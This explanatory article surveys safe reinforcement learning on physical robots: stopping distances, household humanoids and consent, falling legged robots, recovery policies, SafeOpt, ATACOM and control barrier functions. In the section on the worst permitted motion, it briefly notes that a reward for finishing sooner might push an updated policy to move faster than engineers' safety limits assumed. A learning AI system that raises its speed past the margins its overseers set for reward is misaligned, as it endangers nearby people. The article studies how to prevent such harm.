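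The required distance grows quickly with speed. At 2 m/s with the same deceleration, the robot needs 0.6 seconds and 0.6 m to stop, and the required distance rises to 1.92 m. Slow reactions increase it even more. The robot in the original example would need 3.23 m if it took a full second to react. Google's sorting policy made one decision a second, so a stop that depended on the policy could come that late, which is why a separate controller has to stop the robot.

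A robot at an office bin cannot easily stay 0.89 m from everyone, because people walk up to use the bin. It would have to pause each time. Force limiting lets the robot keep working, but only if it moves gently enough that contact is acceptable.

### The worst permitted motion

When a policy keeps changing, its past behavior is a poor guide to either limit. Suppose engineers observe that this week's version never moves the arm faster than 0.3 m/s. With the same reaction time and brakes, about 0.35 m of separation would then be enough. If next week's version moves the arm at 1 m/s and the stop still triggers at 0.35 m, the arm and the person collide after about 0.13 seconds, when the arm has barely begun to brake. A reward for finishing sooner might encourage this increase in speed.

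Engineers therefore need to base their calculations on the fastest movement, longest reach and hardest push that the controller beneath the policy permits, even if no version of the policy has reached them yet. A monitor can use the robot's measured speed instead, but it must then assume that the robot accelerates as hard as the controller allows until the brakes act. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, lists a new test for the maximum force of one class of industrial robot. A limit built into the machine is useful because it applies to any policy that runs on it.

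However, limiting a robot's motion does not make every action safe. Google's robots found glass bottles in the trays, and a slow, gentle arm can still cut someone with broken glass. A worst-case assessment therefore has to include whatever the robot might be holding.

ISO 10218 was written for factories. Part 1 of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots in places open to the public and household consumer products from its scope. Designers of office and home robots can use its methods, but a certificate under it would not cover a robot that folds laundry in a home.

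### How household humanoids gather training data

Several companies now sell or test humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, for the home. The American-Norwegian firm 1X opened orders in October 2025 for NEO, a soft-bodied robot that weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000. Figure AI began testing its third model in homes in late 2025, according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, an article by a product-liability lawyer.

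1X offers owners of its NEO home robot a session with an "Expert" for any chore the robot does not yet know, according to its product page, *NEO Home Robot*. The Expert is an employee in the United States who sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body using a virtual-reality headset. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the product, reports that each session also helps to improve the model that runs NEO.

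The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes this as a deliberate training method. In an interview covered by Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, he explained that when the robot fails while working on its own, an operator takes over and produces a high-quality example for retraining. The company also trains on videos of people doing chores. HIL-SERL, the method for robot arms that learn from an operator's corrections, uses human help similarly, but its operator stands beside the arm. A remote operator sees only what the cameras show and must work with network delay.

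Claims that the robots learn by themselves need more caution. In a January press release, 1X (2026) announced that NEO was "starting to learn on its own". The release describes a video model, trained on internet footage and then on robot data, that is meant to let NEO attempt unfamiliar tasks. This is the company's own claim, and a robot can attempt a new task without updating its policy during the attempt. Mondaq goes further, stating that Figure's robot "learns in real time", but cites no evidence. The method 1X has described in most detail is fleet learning, in which people supply many of the best examples.

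There is little independent evidence of what NEO can do. In an early press test, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. According to SMARTmania, a person controlled all of these movements remotely. Mondaq puts NEO's autonomy at 60–70% without giving a source, while OODAloop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that 1X had not specified which functions would work without help. The same report says 1X plans to deliver the robots by December 2026, so there is little experience yet from ordinary homes.

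### What residents and visitors can agree to

Owners have some control over the data NEO collects. According to SMARTmania, the owner must schedule each session and then let the operator in by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is connected. The company promises to blur people in the operator's view, let owners mark rooms as off limits, and make data sharing optional. But Børnich describes a social contract in which early buyers provide data from their homes, because the firm cannot improve the robot without it.

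These controls have practical limits. Blurring faces does not hide letters on a table, and a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it. A visitor may not know what the coloured lights mean.

The owner's agreement also does not cover everyone else in the house. A Mondaq article points out that guests have not agreed to anything, that a US federal rule requires verifiable parental consent for collecting data from children under 13, and that Illinois requires written consent for biometric identifiers such as face geometry. Illinois sets damages at $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. The article argues that these laws will apply to home robots, but it cites no court ruling that applies them to one.

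Consent to recording is also separate from consent to physical risk. An adult guest who accepts a camera in the room has not agreed to have a 30 kg machine walk behind them on the stairs, and a young child cannot judge either. Even the owner's consent is incomplete if an update changes how the robot moves. For meaningful consent, the company would need to tell owners which limits will stay fixed through every update, such as the robot's top speed, its maximum force and the tasks it will not do. NEO will not cook at launch, for example, but 1X could remove that limit later.

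Google's office workers had less choice than NEO's owners. They weren't part of the project, but the robots trained on the waste they threw away, and workers who wanted to avoid the robots might have had to use a bin farther away.

### Injuries and complaints

In 2026, humanoid makers told a reporter that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by their robots (Mint, *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*). This is weak evidence because the companies are describing their own products, and the article doesn't include the number of hours the robots have spent near people. Even if they had spent 100,000 hours near people without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as one every 33,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,000 homes each running a robot for two hours a day would have about 22 serious injuries a year.

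Smaller incidents have occurred in public. Kikar HaShabbat's *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל*, an Israeli news report, describes a humanoid that kicked a child during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang. According to official accounts, the child was not badly hurt. At a restaurant in California, another robot began moving uncontrollably, struck a table and sent dishes and food towards the diners. Neither case is known to involve a policy that was learning at the time, but both show the risk to people within reach of a robot that is not stopped in time.

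The most serious complaint is from Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, who sued the company after it dismissed him in September 2025. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports his allegations that the robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one malfunctioned and cut a gash about 6 mm deep into a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel also claims that the company gutted a safety plan he had presented to investors. Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. Thubron mentions no injuries and no court finding on either side's claims.

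### Robots that fall when they lose power

Both safeguards depend on the robot being able to stop safely. Cutting the power usually works for an arm bolted to a bench, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. "It can fall over and crush you," the safety engineer Michele Silva warned in the Wall Street Journal story, which Mint republished.

A falling humanoid releases much more energy than a typical contact with a robot arm. If a 30 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 235 joules. An 80 kg humanoid releases about 630 joules in the same drop, compared with 6 joules for the moving arm in the earlier example. Only part of the energy from a fall would reach a person underneath, but limiting the robot's hand speed does not reduce it.

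Makers are trying different ways to reduce the danger of a robot falling on someone. Neura Robotics says that its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Kneeling brings the robot's weight closer to the ground before anything goes wrong, but it works only if the robot detects the person in time. Agility's robots at one car-parts factory still work inside a plexiglass enclosure. Other companies avoid the problem by using a heavy wheeled base.

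No published ISO standard yet deals specifically with industrial robots that must balance. ISO noted in its proposal for one that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility and that its standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is at the committee-draft stage. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports a target publication date of May 2028.

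That draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers only industrial environments, according to its abstract. Household humanoids are closer to the scope of ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for service robots. The catalogue entry for its revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), still listed it as unpublished in early 2026. Until standards cover these robots better, buyers depend largely on each maker's own tests of what its robot does when it loses its balance.

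## Legged robots that fall while learning to walk

A robot learning to walk has to keep its balance while it experiments. Like the household humanoids, it may fall if an operator cuts the power to end a bad attempt.

A table stays up because its centre of mass lies above the area between its legs. When a walking robot lifts a foot, the area between its supporting feet shrinks. A four-legged robot standing on two diagonal feet has little more than a line to balance on. Koryakovskiy (2018), in *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics*, describes a two-legged robot as statically unstable while it stands on one leg, meaning it would topple if it froze in that position. Standing still may also need control, because even a robot on four bent legs sinks to the floor if its motors stop holding it up.

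The robot also has little time to correct an error. In a simple model, the robot is a weight on top of a thin stick of height h. A small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a body 25 cm above the ground, this is 0.16 seconds, so the lean nearly doubles every tenth of a second, which is less time than a person needs to press a stop button.

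### Google's two controllers

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let a real four-legged robot, the 12.7 kg Unitree A1, practise new ways of moving while a second controller was ready to keep it from falling. The policy in training chose features of the gait, such as how often to step and how far apart to place the feet, and a conventional controller calculated the forces. This arrangement probably prevented some falls by itself, because even a poor choice usually produced some kind of step.

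The recovery policy took over as soon as the robot's current state crossed any of these limits:

- The body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm.
- It tilted more than about 15 degrees forwards, backwards or sideways.
- It moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s.
- It rolled sideways faster than about 29 degrees per second.

The team counted a fall when the body dropped below 10 cm.

Yang and colleagues chose the first limits using the capture point, the spot where a robot must put its foot to come to rest. In the stick model, this point lies v√(h/g) beyond the body, where v is the robot's speed, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 m/s and a height of 25 cm, the distance is 8 cm, within the 10 cm that the team allowed for the A1. They then adjusted the limits to prevent falls while the real robot took random actions.

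The method uses prediction only to decide when to hand control back to the learner. An approximate model of the robot's motion predicts what would happen over the next fraction of a second if the learner took over. If any of the predicted states would set off the trigger again, the recovery policy keeps control, which avoids rapid switching between the two. The real A1 did not have enough computing time for this check, so its recovery policy kept control for one second instead. The real-world results therefore do not test the predictive part of the method.

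| Task | Training time | Falls | Steps under recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% later | 34% less energy than the normal trot |
| Walking with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first round | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than normal |
| Balancing on two diagonal legs | 28 minutes | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% later | Up to 4 hops instead of 2 |

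The paper reports only that there were fewer than five falls in the balancing task, and the exact figure comes from Yang's article for Google. The training times add up to 102 minutes, but the paper's abstract gives 115. The robot walked back to its starting place by itself after each attempt, so people had to reset it only after a fall.

The robot trained for 74 minutes on the two walking tasks without falling. This is a good result for a policy learning from scratch, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as one fall every 25 minutes. The balancing result is weaker because the policy had already trained in simulation and, if the share of time spent in recovery fell steadily, the learner controlled the robot for only about 7 of the 28 minutes.

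A recovery policy can also prevent falls by taking control from the learner most of the time. Yang and colleagues tried an earlier method, Recovery RL, in which a neural network estimates the danger. With this method, the robot also had no falls in the first round of walking with its feet close together, but the recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps.

### Learning from another controller's actions

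If the robot tips to the left and the learner chooses a narrow step that would end in a fall, the recovery policy makes a wide step instead, and the robot stays up. Yang and colleagues' program stored the narrow step with the reward that followed, minus one point for needing recovery. The penalty discourages risky behavior, but the record still links the narrow step to a result that the wide step caused.

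Storing the recovery policy's wide step causes a different problem for PPO, a standard algorithm for training walking robots, because PPO assumes that the learner's current policy chose every action in its data. The algorithm behind the robot arms that learn from human corrections can use actions from any source. The usual remedy for PPO is to weight each action by how likely the learner was to choose it, divided by how likely the recovery policy was to choose it. This ratio is undefined if the recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state.

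Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, offer a correction, which they tested only in simulation. PPO makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. The corrected update follows the average, over many attempts, of

(sum of ∇ log π(action | state) over the steps where the learner acted) × total reward

The term ∇ log π(action | state) is the change to the policy's network that would most increase the probability of that action. The sum leaves out the recovery steps, but the total reward still includes their consequences. If the recovery policy acts from step 61 to step 80 of a 100-step attempt, the update adjusts the learner's choices at the other 80 steps. If the rescue fails at step 80, the attempt ends there and the fall counts against the learner's choices in the first 60 steps.

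Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this average gives the right direction for improving the reward that the two controllers earn together. The average can omit the recovery steps because the recovery policy stays fixed while the learner's network changes. The proof does not cover all of the practical algorithm, because the algorithm keeps PPO's usual approximations.

The program also calculates the value of a rescue from its outcome. The robot earns no reward during recovery, so a successful rescue lasting k steps is worth γᵏ times the estimated value of the state it leads to. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a 20-step rescue that leads to a state worth 100 points is worth about 82 points. A failed rescue receives only the penalty for falling, discounted in a similar way.

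With the recovery steps left out, the learner gets no direct instruction on what to do in danger. The program therefore also trains it to imitate the recovery policy, but only in rescues that succeeded. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, all 10 training runs with this filter reached the target reward, while no version without it did so in more than 2 of 10.

Compared with PPO without a recovery policy, SafeExplorer reduced the average number of training falls from 37,600 to 866 on Ant and from 17,458 to 830 on a model of the Unitree Go1. On a simpler robot that moves only in a vertical plane, falls dropped from 3,899 to 15. The correction accounts for only part of the reduction, since a version with the same recovery policy but no corrections also had far fewer falls than PPO alone. That version had 5.2, 3.4 and 11 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on the three robots.

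These comparisons also exclude falls during the training of the recovery policy. When Daneshmand and colleagues count those falls, SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO shrinks to a factor of 2.0 on Ant, 2.8 on the Go1 and 21.3 on the simpler robot. They do not claim that the method is ready for training real robots from scratch. The Go1 run took 16 million steps, which would be 89 hours of walking at 50 steps a second, and few laboratories would accept 830 falls.

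### When recovery starts too late

A recovery policy can prevent a fall only if it takes over early enough. On the A1, it took over when the body was 10 cm above the height that counted as a fall. If the legs gave way completely, the body would drop that far in about 0.14 seconds. In the stick model, a robot tipping past 15 degrees would reach about 28 degrees after a delay of a tenth of a second. The foot would then have to land much farther out to stop the fall, perhaps farther than the leg can reach.

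Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rescues occasionally failed, and they blame flaws in both the recovery policy and its trigger. Starting recovery earlier could prevent more falls, but it gives the learner less practice. In simulation, they halved the sideways speed and roll rate permitted before recovery starts while the robot learned to walk with its feet close together. Average falls during training dropped from 335 to 275, a difference that could be due to chance. The recovery policy acted more than twice as often, and the learner's final reward fell from 1,575 to 677.

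The simulated robot fell less often when the system waited longer before handing control back. With no look-ahead, it fell 551 times during training. When the model had to predict 0.32 seconds without another trigger before control was handed back, it fell 204 times, and the reward dropped only from 1,517 to 1,433. The real A1 might therefore benefit from a faster computer that could look further ahead.

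Switching controllers can itself destabilize the robot. In a simulated pacing task, where the legs on each side move together, the robot fell in 9.5% of attempts, compared with 2.5% when walking with its feet close together. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher rate partly to the sudden switch from pacing to the recovery policy's different gait.

An unreliable recovery policy can be worse than none. On Ant, 8.7% of rescues during SafeExplorer's training ended in a fall. At that rate, a robot that needs rescuing 20 times an hour would fall almost twice an hour. Daneshmand and colleagues also adapted the 2022 penalty rule to PPO and tested it on Ant with the same kind of recovery policy. The robot fell 55,202 times, more than it did without a recovery policy. They attribute this to the learner repeatedly returning to dangerous states and never learning to avoid them. They recommend measuring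 how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training.

### Exploration noise and gearbox damage

Learning can wear out a robot even without falls. Leo, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), had a boom to stop it falling sideways and an arm to help it stand up again. Its gearboxes still lasted only five minutes when it learned without first observing a working controller. The learning program changed the motor forces so abruptly that the gear teeth kept separating and striking each other.

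Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, used a simulator of Leo to find out whether a different pattern of exploration would do less damage. They measured gearbox fatigue and the number of falls, along with the reward. Thirty times a second, the policy chose one of seven voltages between −10.7 and +10.7 volts for each motor it controlled. The team began with four methods from earlier work:

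- **Greedy:** always take the action with the highest estimated value.
- **ε-greedy:** usually take that action, but sometimes choose any voltage at random. A motor can go from full reverse to full forward in one step.
- **PADA:** choose only the previous voltage or one next to it, even when not exploring. A full reversal then takes at least six steps, or 0.2 seconds.
- **Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise:** add a disturbance that changes gradually, so that the motor gets a push in much the same direction for several steps.

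The last method updates the disturbance n at each step by the rule

new n = old n + θ(μ − old n) + σ × random number

Here μ is the average the disturbance returns to, θ is how fast it returns, and σ is the strength of the new randomness. With μ at 0 and θ at 0.15 (an invented value), a disturbance of 4 volts would still average about 1.8 volts five steps later.

Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise earned the highest reward but caused the most falls. PADA greatly reduced gearbox fatigue, but the robot still fell often, probably because small voltage changes put less stress on the gears but prevent the quick correction that could stop a stumble. Koryakovskiy and colleagues also tested four new combinations of these methods. One, with gradually changing noise, did better than ε-greedy on fatigue, falls and reward, so reducing one kind of damage does not always increase the other.

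Designers can also include wear among the policy's inputs. In *SATA* (2025), a method for training walking robots, the policy receives a running estimate of fatigue in each joint and loses reward for putting high loads on fatigued joints. This can spread the work more evenly among the legs, but only if the estimate is accurate.

### Learning on a robot that wears out

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, designed a four-legged robot to survive its mistakes. The robot is based on the simulated Ant. It weighs 1.2 kg, has motors that are large for its size, and cannot hit itself with its legs. It can keep walking on its back if the software allows its knees their full range of movement.

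The robot learned by walking back and forth inside a circle with a radius of 30 cm. When it crossed the edge, the direction that earned reward reversed, so nobody had to carry it back to the start. People mainly intervened to untangle the power and data cables. With one algorithm, the robot learned to walk at 2 to 4 cm/s within about an hour in all five 80-minute trials, even though about a quarter of its decisions were random. With another, cutting the initial period of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes) left performance about the same.

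Nevertheless, walking gradually wore holes in the robot's feet, which the team covered with rubbery 3D-printed socks. The feet also ground fine dust from the fibreboard floor, and the dust changed the friction. A leg broke during one trial, but the researchers repaired it within 10 minutes and continued. Earlier in development, they had found cracked leg housings and worn plastic gears.

Damage and wear change the robot that the policy is learning to control. A push that moved the robot forwards on new feet may make it slip on worn ones. One algorithm could store a million steps, but an 80-minute trial produced only about 40,000, so it kept learning from data collected in the first minutes even though the feet had changed since then. Lupu and colleagues see these changes as a reason for robots to keep learning during use, although more practice also causes more wear.

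Wear could also make a recovery trigger unsafe. The A1's limits depended on the recovery policy being able to stop the robot with a well-placed step. If a worn foot slides on that step, the same limits may trigger recovery too late. Engineers would need to retest the trigger as the feet and floor change, even if the recovery software stays the same.

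## Drones and robot arms that learn within calculated safety limits

Yang and colleagues set some of the limits that triggered the A1's recovery policy by adjusting them on the robot until it stopped falling. Other researchers try to calculate before each trial, or before each movement, whether it is safe enough. The resulting guarantee holds only if the calculation's assumptions about the machine are true.

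### Tuning a drone with SafeOpt

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a method called SafeOpt on a small four-rotor drone. The drone could already fly. In one horizontal direction, its controller chose how far to tilt by the rule

tilt = k₁ × (distance from target) + k₂ × speed

and the program had to find the best values for k₁ and k₂. These numbers, called gains, set how strongly the drone reacts. With badly chosen gains, each correction can overshoot by more than the last until the drone crashes.

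SafeOpt works in a loop:

1. The drone flies with gains known to be safe, and the program scores the flight.
2. The program estimates the score for every other setting, with an error band around each estimate.
3. It counts a setting as safe if the lower edge of its band is at or above a chosen threshold.
4. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set if they score well. The drone flies with whichever of these has the widest error band.
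5. The program adds the new score to its data and returns to step 2.

Suppose there is only one gain. A flight at a gain of 1.0 scores 0.8, the threshold is 0.5, and the designers assume that the score changes by at most 2 per unit of gain. The worst possible score at a gain g is then

0.8 − 2 × |g − 1.0|

This stays at or above 0.5 as long as the gain g is within 0.15 of 1.0, so the next flight may use a gain of 1.15. If that flight scores 0.9, the safe range extends by another 0.2, to 1.35. If it scores 0.6, the range extends by only 0.05, to 1.20.

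But if the score can really change by 4 per unit of gain, the flight at 1.15 could score 0.2, far below the threshold. The designers could not detect this danger from the first flight. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumed rate, which they have to choose before they have much data to check it.

The original SafeOpt used a maximum rate of this kind. Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting. They set the lower edge of the band two standard deviations below the estimate. They still had to assume how quickly the score changes, which they did by choosing a length-scale. They used 0.05 for each gain, meaning that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could change the score a lot. If the length-scale is too long, the error bands are too narrow and the program takes steps that are too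 large. The team recommends cautious values, although these require more flights.

The program chose from 10,000 combinations of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive gains that were certain to crash the drone. It started with both gains at −0.4, which made the drone stable but slow to settle. In 30 five-second tests, each requiring the drone to move 1 metre, no score fell below the threshold, and the best gains gave a smooth, fast response. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a standard optimiser would have started by trying 0.1 for both gains, where its model was most uncertain, and made the drone unstable.

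Thirty tests without a violation are encouraging, but the error band was not especially strict. If the model is right, the true score has a 2.3% chance of lying more than two standard deviations below the estimate. If 30 independent tests were all exactly at that limit, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%, though most of the tests probably had more margin. "Safe" meant only that the drone scored well enough at reaching its target without excessive effort, which would rule out an unstable drone but not a stable one flying towards a person.

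The search also becomes impractical with many settings. Testing 100 values for each of two gains takes 10,000 combinations, but ten gains would take 100 billion billion. A neural network can have thousands of adjustable values, so to train one safely, researchers usually restrict the machine's movements instead of checking every combination of its values.

### An air-hockey arm with a restricted choice of motions

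*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) took this approach with a robot arm that plays air hockey. The arm has to strike the puck hard while keeping its mallet on the table and away from the borders. The team wrote each limit as a function k of the arm's state that must not exceed zero. For a border, k could be the mallet's position minus the border's position. Other limits can cover the joints' angles and speeds. In a simulated version of the game, *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires parts of the arm to stay above a minimum height.

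Their method, ATACOM, adds a variable μ to each limit, which represents the remaining margin:

k(state) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

When the mallet is 20 cm from the border, k is −0.2 and μ is 0.2. The learner chooses a command, and ATACOM converts it into a motion that keeps the equation true, so the learner does not control the motors directly. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the same team, compares this to moving on the surface of a sphere, where a point whose velocity is always tangent to the surface never leaves it.

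The conversion also makes the margin shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. In a simplified version, a full-strength command towards the border might move the mallet at a speed, in metres per second, of 5 times the remaining margin in metres. The mallet would move at 1 m/s when it is 20 cm from the border, 0.5 m/s at 10 cm and 0.05 m/s at 1 cm, so it would never quite reach it. Movement parallel to the border can stay fast. The learner can choose commands at random, because every command produces a permitted motion.

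In practice the arm moves in small steps, and a straight step along a curved surface ends slightly off it. On a sphere with a radius of 1 metre, a 1 cm step ends 0.05 mm above the surface. These errors would build up, so ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the arm back. According to the Robohub article, the violations can be made very small but not zero. The team does not consider this a major problem, since real sensors and motors are imprecise anyway.

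Liu and colleagues prove that the arm stays within its limits, or returns to them after a small violation, under several conditions:

- The designers know the limits and can write them as smooth functions.
- They know how the arm responds to its motors.
- The motors are strong enough to produce the motion that ATACOM calculates.
- The arm never reaches more limits at once than it has independent controls. For an arm with seven separately controlled joints, the maximum is seven.

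If outside disturbances stay below a known size, the violations stay below a known size too.

Earlier work with ATACOM put only finished policies on real robots. Liu and colleagues report the first use of the method to keep training a policy on a real arm during this fast game. This training fine-tuned an existing policy, so the arm did not have to learn the game from scratch.

### Control barrier functions

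Control barrier functions are another common way to keep a machine within known limits. The designers define a function h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger, such as the distance to a wall. In its simplest form, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The margin h may shrink no faster than α times its current value. With α at 5 per second, the machine may move towards the wall at up to 1 m/s from 20 cm away and up to 0.5 m/s from 10 cm away. At the edge, where h is zero, the margin must not shrink at all.

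Engineers usually apply the rule through a safety filter, a program between the learner and the motors. If the learner's action satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest action that does. At 10 cm from the wall, the filter allows a command to approach at 0.4 m/s but reduces commands of 0.8 and 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s.

ATACOM would scale the commands instead, so in the simplified example a full-strength command gives 0.5 m/s and a half-strength one gives 0.25 m/s. A filter interferes less with gentle actions, but in this example the learner cannot find out whether a command of 0.8 or 1 m/s is better, because both have the same result. Filters also often have to solve a small optimisation problem at every step, and Liu and colleagues count avoiding this as an advantage of ATACOM.

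Both methods depend on knowing how the machine moves. A drone cannot change speed instantly, so its margin must leave room to stop:

h = distance to wall − speed² / (2 × braking rate)

A drone that flies at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop. If a weak battery reduces the braking rate to 3 m/s², it needs 0.67 m. A safety filter that still uses 4 m/s² could let the drone hit a wall, because its stopping-distance check would pass until the drone was 0.5 m away.

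### Learning the model during training

Two methods from ETH Zurich, published in 2026, learn how the machine responds while it trains. Andreas Krause, who also worked on the SafeOpt drone, co-wrote both papers. Both methods use the constrained learning problem, in which expected cost must stay within a limit d, but they require this in every episode, not only after training.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that is already safe but not very good at the task. Before each action, their program, SOOPER, checks whether

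cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost to come < d

The estimate assumes that the learner takes its proposed action and the cautious policy controls everything afterwards. It adds a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain, and the full version also gives later costs less weight. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted further cost is 3. A penalty of 2 brings the total to 9, so the learner may act, but a penalty of 4 brings it to 11, so the cautious policy acts instead. The method works much like a recovery policy, except that it switches based on a predicted cost rather than a fixed limit on, say, the robot's tilt.

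The learner does much of its practice inside the learned model. A practice run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the learner then receives only the reward the cautious policy would be expected to earn. This encourages the learner to find better routes that need no takeover. When Wendl and colleagues removed this rule in two simulated tasks, costs stayed high. In another simulated task, they replaced the cautious policy with a simple program that braked. Costs stayed within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly because braking brought it no closer to its goal.

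The method from Vignola and colleagues samples several models of how the machine might behave and accepts a policy only if its expected penalty for unsafe behavior stays below a tightened limit in all of them. The policy must also take the machine through situations where the model's predictions are uncertain enough for the new data to be informative. Training ends when no safe policy meets this second requirement.

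| | Wendl and colleagues | Vignola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | A starting policy that is safe under every model the prior knowledge allows; known bounds on how complex the machine's behavior is and how sharply it can change | At least one policy that is safe, with some margin, under every such model; a known bound on the starting model's error |
| Proved with high probability | Expected cost stays within the limit in every episode; the average loss of reward compared with the best safe policy shrinks towards zero | Expected cost stays within the limit in every episode; training ends after finitely many episodes with a policy close to the best one it can reach safely |
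| Test on a real model race car | Five runs, starting from a policy trained in a simulator | Three runs of 75 episodes, starting from 25,000 recorded steps |
| Result | About twice the starting policy's reward, with cost within the limit | More reward than the starting policy, with cost within the limit |

Both proofs also assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve. Wendl and colleagues tested a different kind in simulation by adding random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, and costs still stayed within the limit.

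Both teams used much the same set-up on the real car, which had to reach a goal behind tyres while a program sent it commands 60 times a second. The results are promising but do not confirm the proofs, which hold only if the error bands contain the car's true behavior. Both teams estimated the uncertainty on the real car from the disagreement among several neural networks, and this method does not guarantee such bands. Vignola and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover the version they ran on the car.

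A calculation gives an idea of the gap. Their proof needs at least one of the sampled models to be close to the truth, which requires a number of models M of at least

M = ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

δ is the accepted chance of failure, n is the number of variables that describe the machine's state (seven for the car), B is the bound on the starting model's error, and φ grows as the required accuracy increases. With B and φ both set to 1 (invented values) and δ at 5%, the formula requires about 109,000 models. The team used five on the car. They describe the formula as a conservative worst case and found that far fewer models were enough in practice. On the car, a version that used only the average of the networks' cost predictions had higher costs during training, so even five models seem to help.

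Vignola and colleagues also set the cost limit so that the car could touch the tyres lightly. Both teams report the car's costs as averages over their runs, so individual drives may have exceeded the limit. Both list stricter limits on individual states as future work, and a robot moving near people would probably need them.

### Limits that nobody can write down

All of these methods require someone to specify the danger in advance. Engineers can measure the position of an air-hockey table's border, but it is much harder to write a formula for "do not spill the soup" or "do not put the glass where a child can reach it".

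Liu and colleagues reply that smooth functions such as neural networks can approximate most of the constraints a robot needs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) applied this idea to ATACOM, using learned functions to estimate the distance to objects with complex shapes, including in tasks where a robot interacts with people. Wendl and colleagues show that a program can learn the cost itself, as long as it adds the estimate's margin of error to the predicted cost.

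These answers make the methods more widely usable, but they replace a known limit with an estimated one. If a learned function overestimates the distance to a person's arm by 5 cm, the robot may come 5 cm too close without breaking any rule in its program. Designers also still have to decide which harms to count, because a program that measures only collisions will not detect spilled soup.

### When the sensors are wrong

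External motion-capture systems tracked the drone and the race car, but a household robot would not have such a system. The safety calculations use the measured position, so an unsafe motion can pass the check if the measurement is wrong.

Designers can allow for errors of a known size by adding a margin. If the measured position may be off by 2 cm and arrives 0.05 seconds late, a robot moving at 2 m/s could be 12 cm from where the program places it. Keeping the robot an extra 12 cm from every obstacle covers this error. Delays caused difficulty on the race car, so Vignola and colleagues gave the policy the last five measurements to help it compensate.

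Such a margin does not help if a camera misses a glass door altogether, because the program has no obstacle to keep away from and its guarantee does not cover the collision. A limit on contact force, like the one on Google's office robots, would still work because it does not depend on the camera.

### Why people are hard to include

ATACOM works best when its limits depend only on things the robot controls, such as its own joints. According to the Robohub article, the method can account for other moving things to some extent, but it checks safety only one step at a time. The team gives the example of prey that avoids each predator individually but still ends up trapped by the group. A robot in a corridor could be trapped in the same way if people approach from both ends, even if each step it takes is safe.

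A robot does not need to predict what people will do if it assumes that they could move in any direction up to some maximum speed, an assumption similar to the one used in the distance calculation for industrial robots. But the area to avoid grows quickly as the robot plans further ahead. At 1.6 m/s, a person could be anywhere within 1.6 metres of their starting point after one second and within 4.8 metres after three. A robot that had to stay 4.8 metres away from people could hardly work in a kitchen.

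### When caution stops the learning

The same trade-off affects SafeOpt. If the designers in the one-gain example assume a maximum rate of 20 instead of 2 as a precaution, the first step shrinks from 0.15 to 0.015. If the score stayed at 0.8 throughout, moving the gain from 1.0 to 2.0 would take 67 steps instead of 7. If the threshold equalled the starting score, the program could not move at all. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore set the threshold about 5% below the performance of their starting controller.

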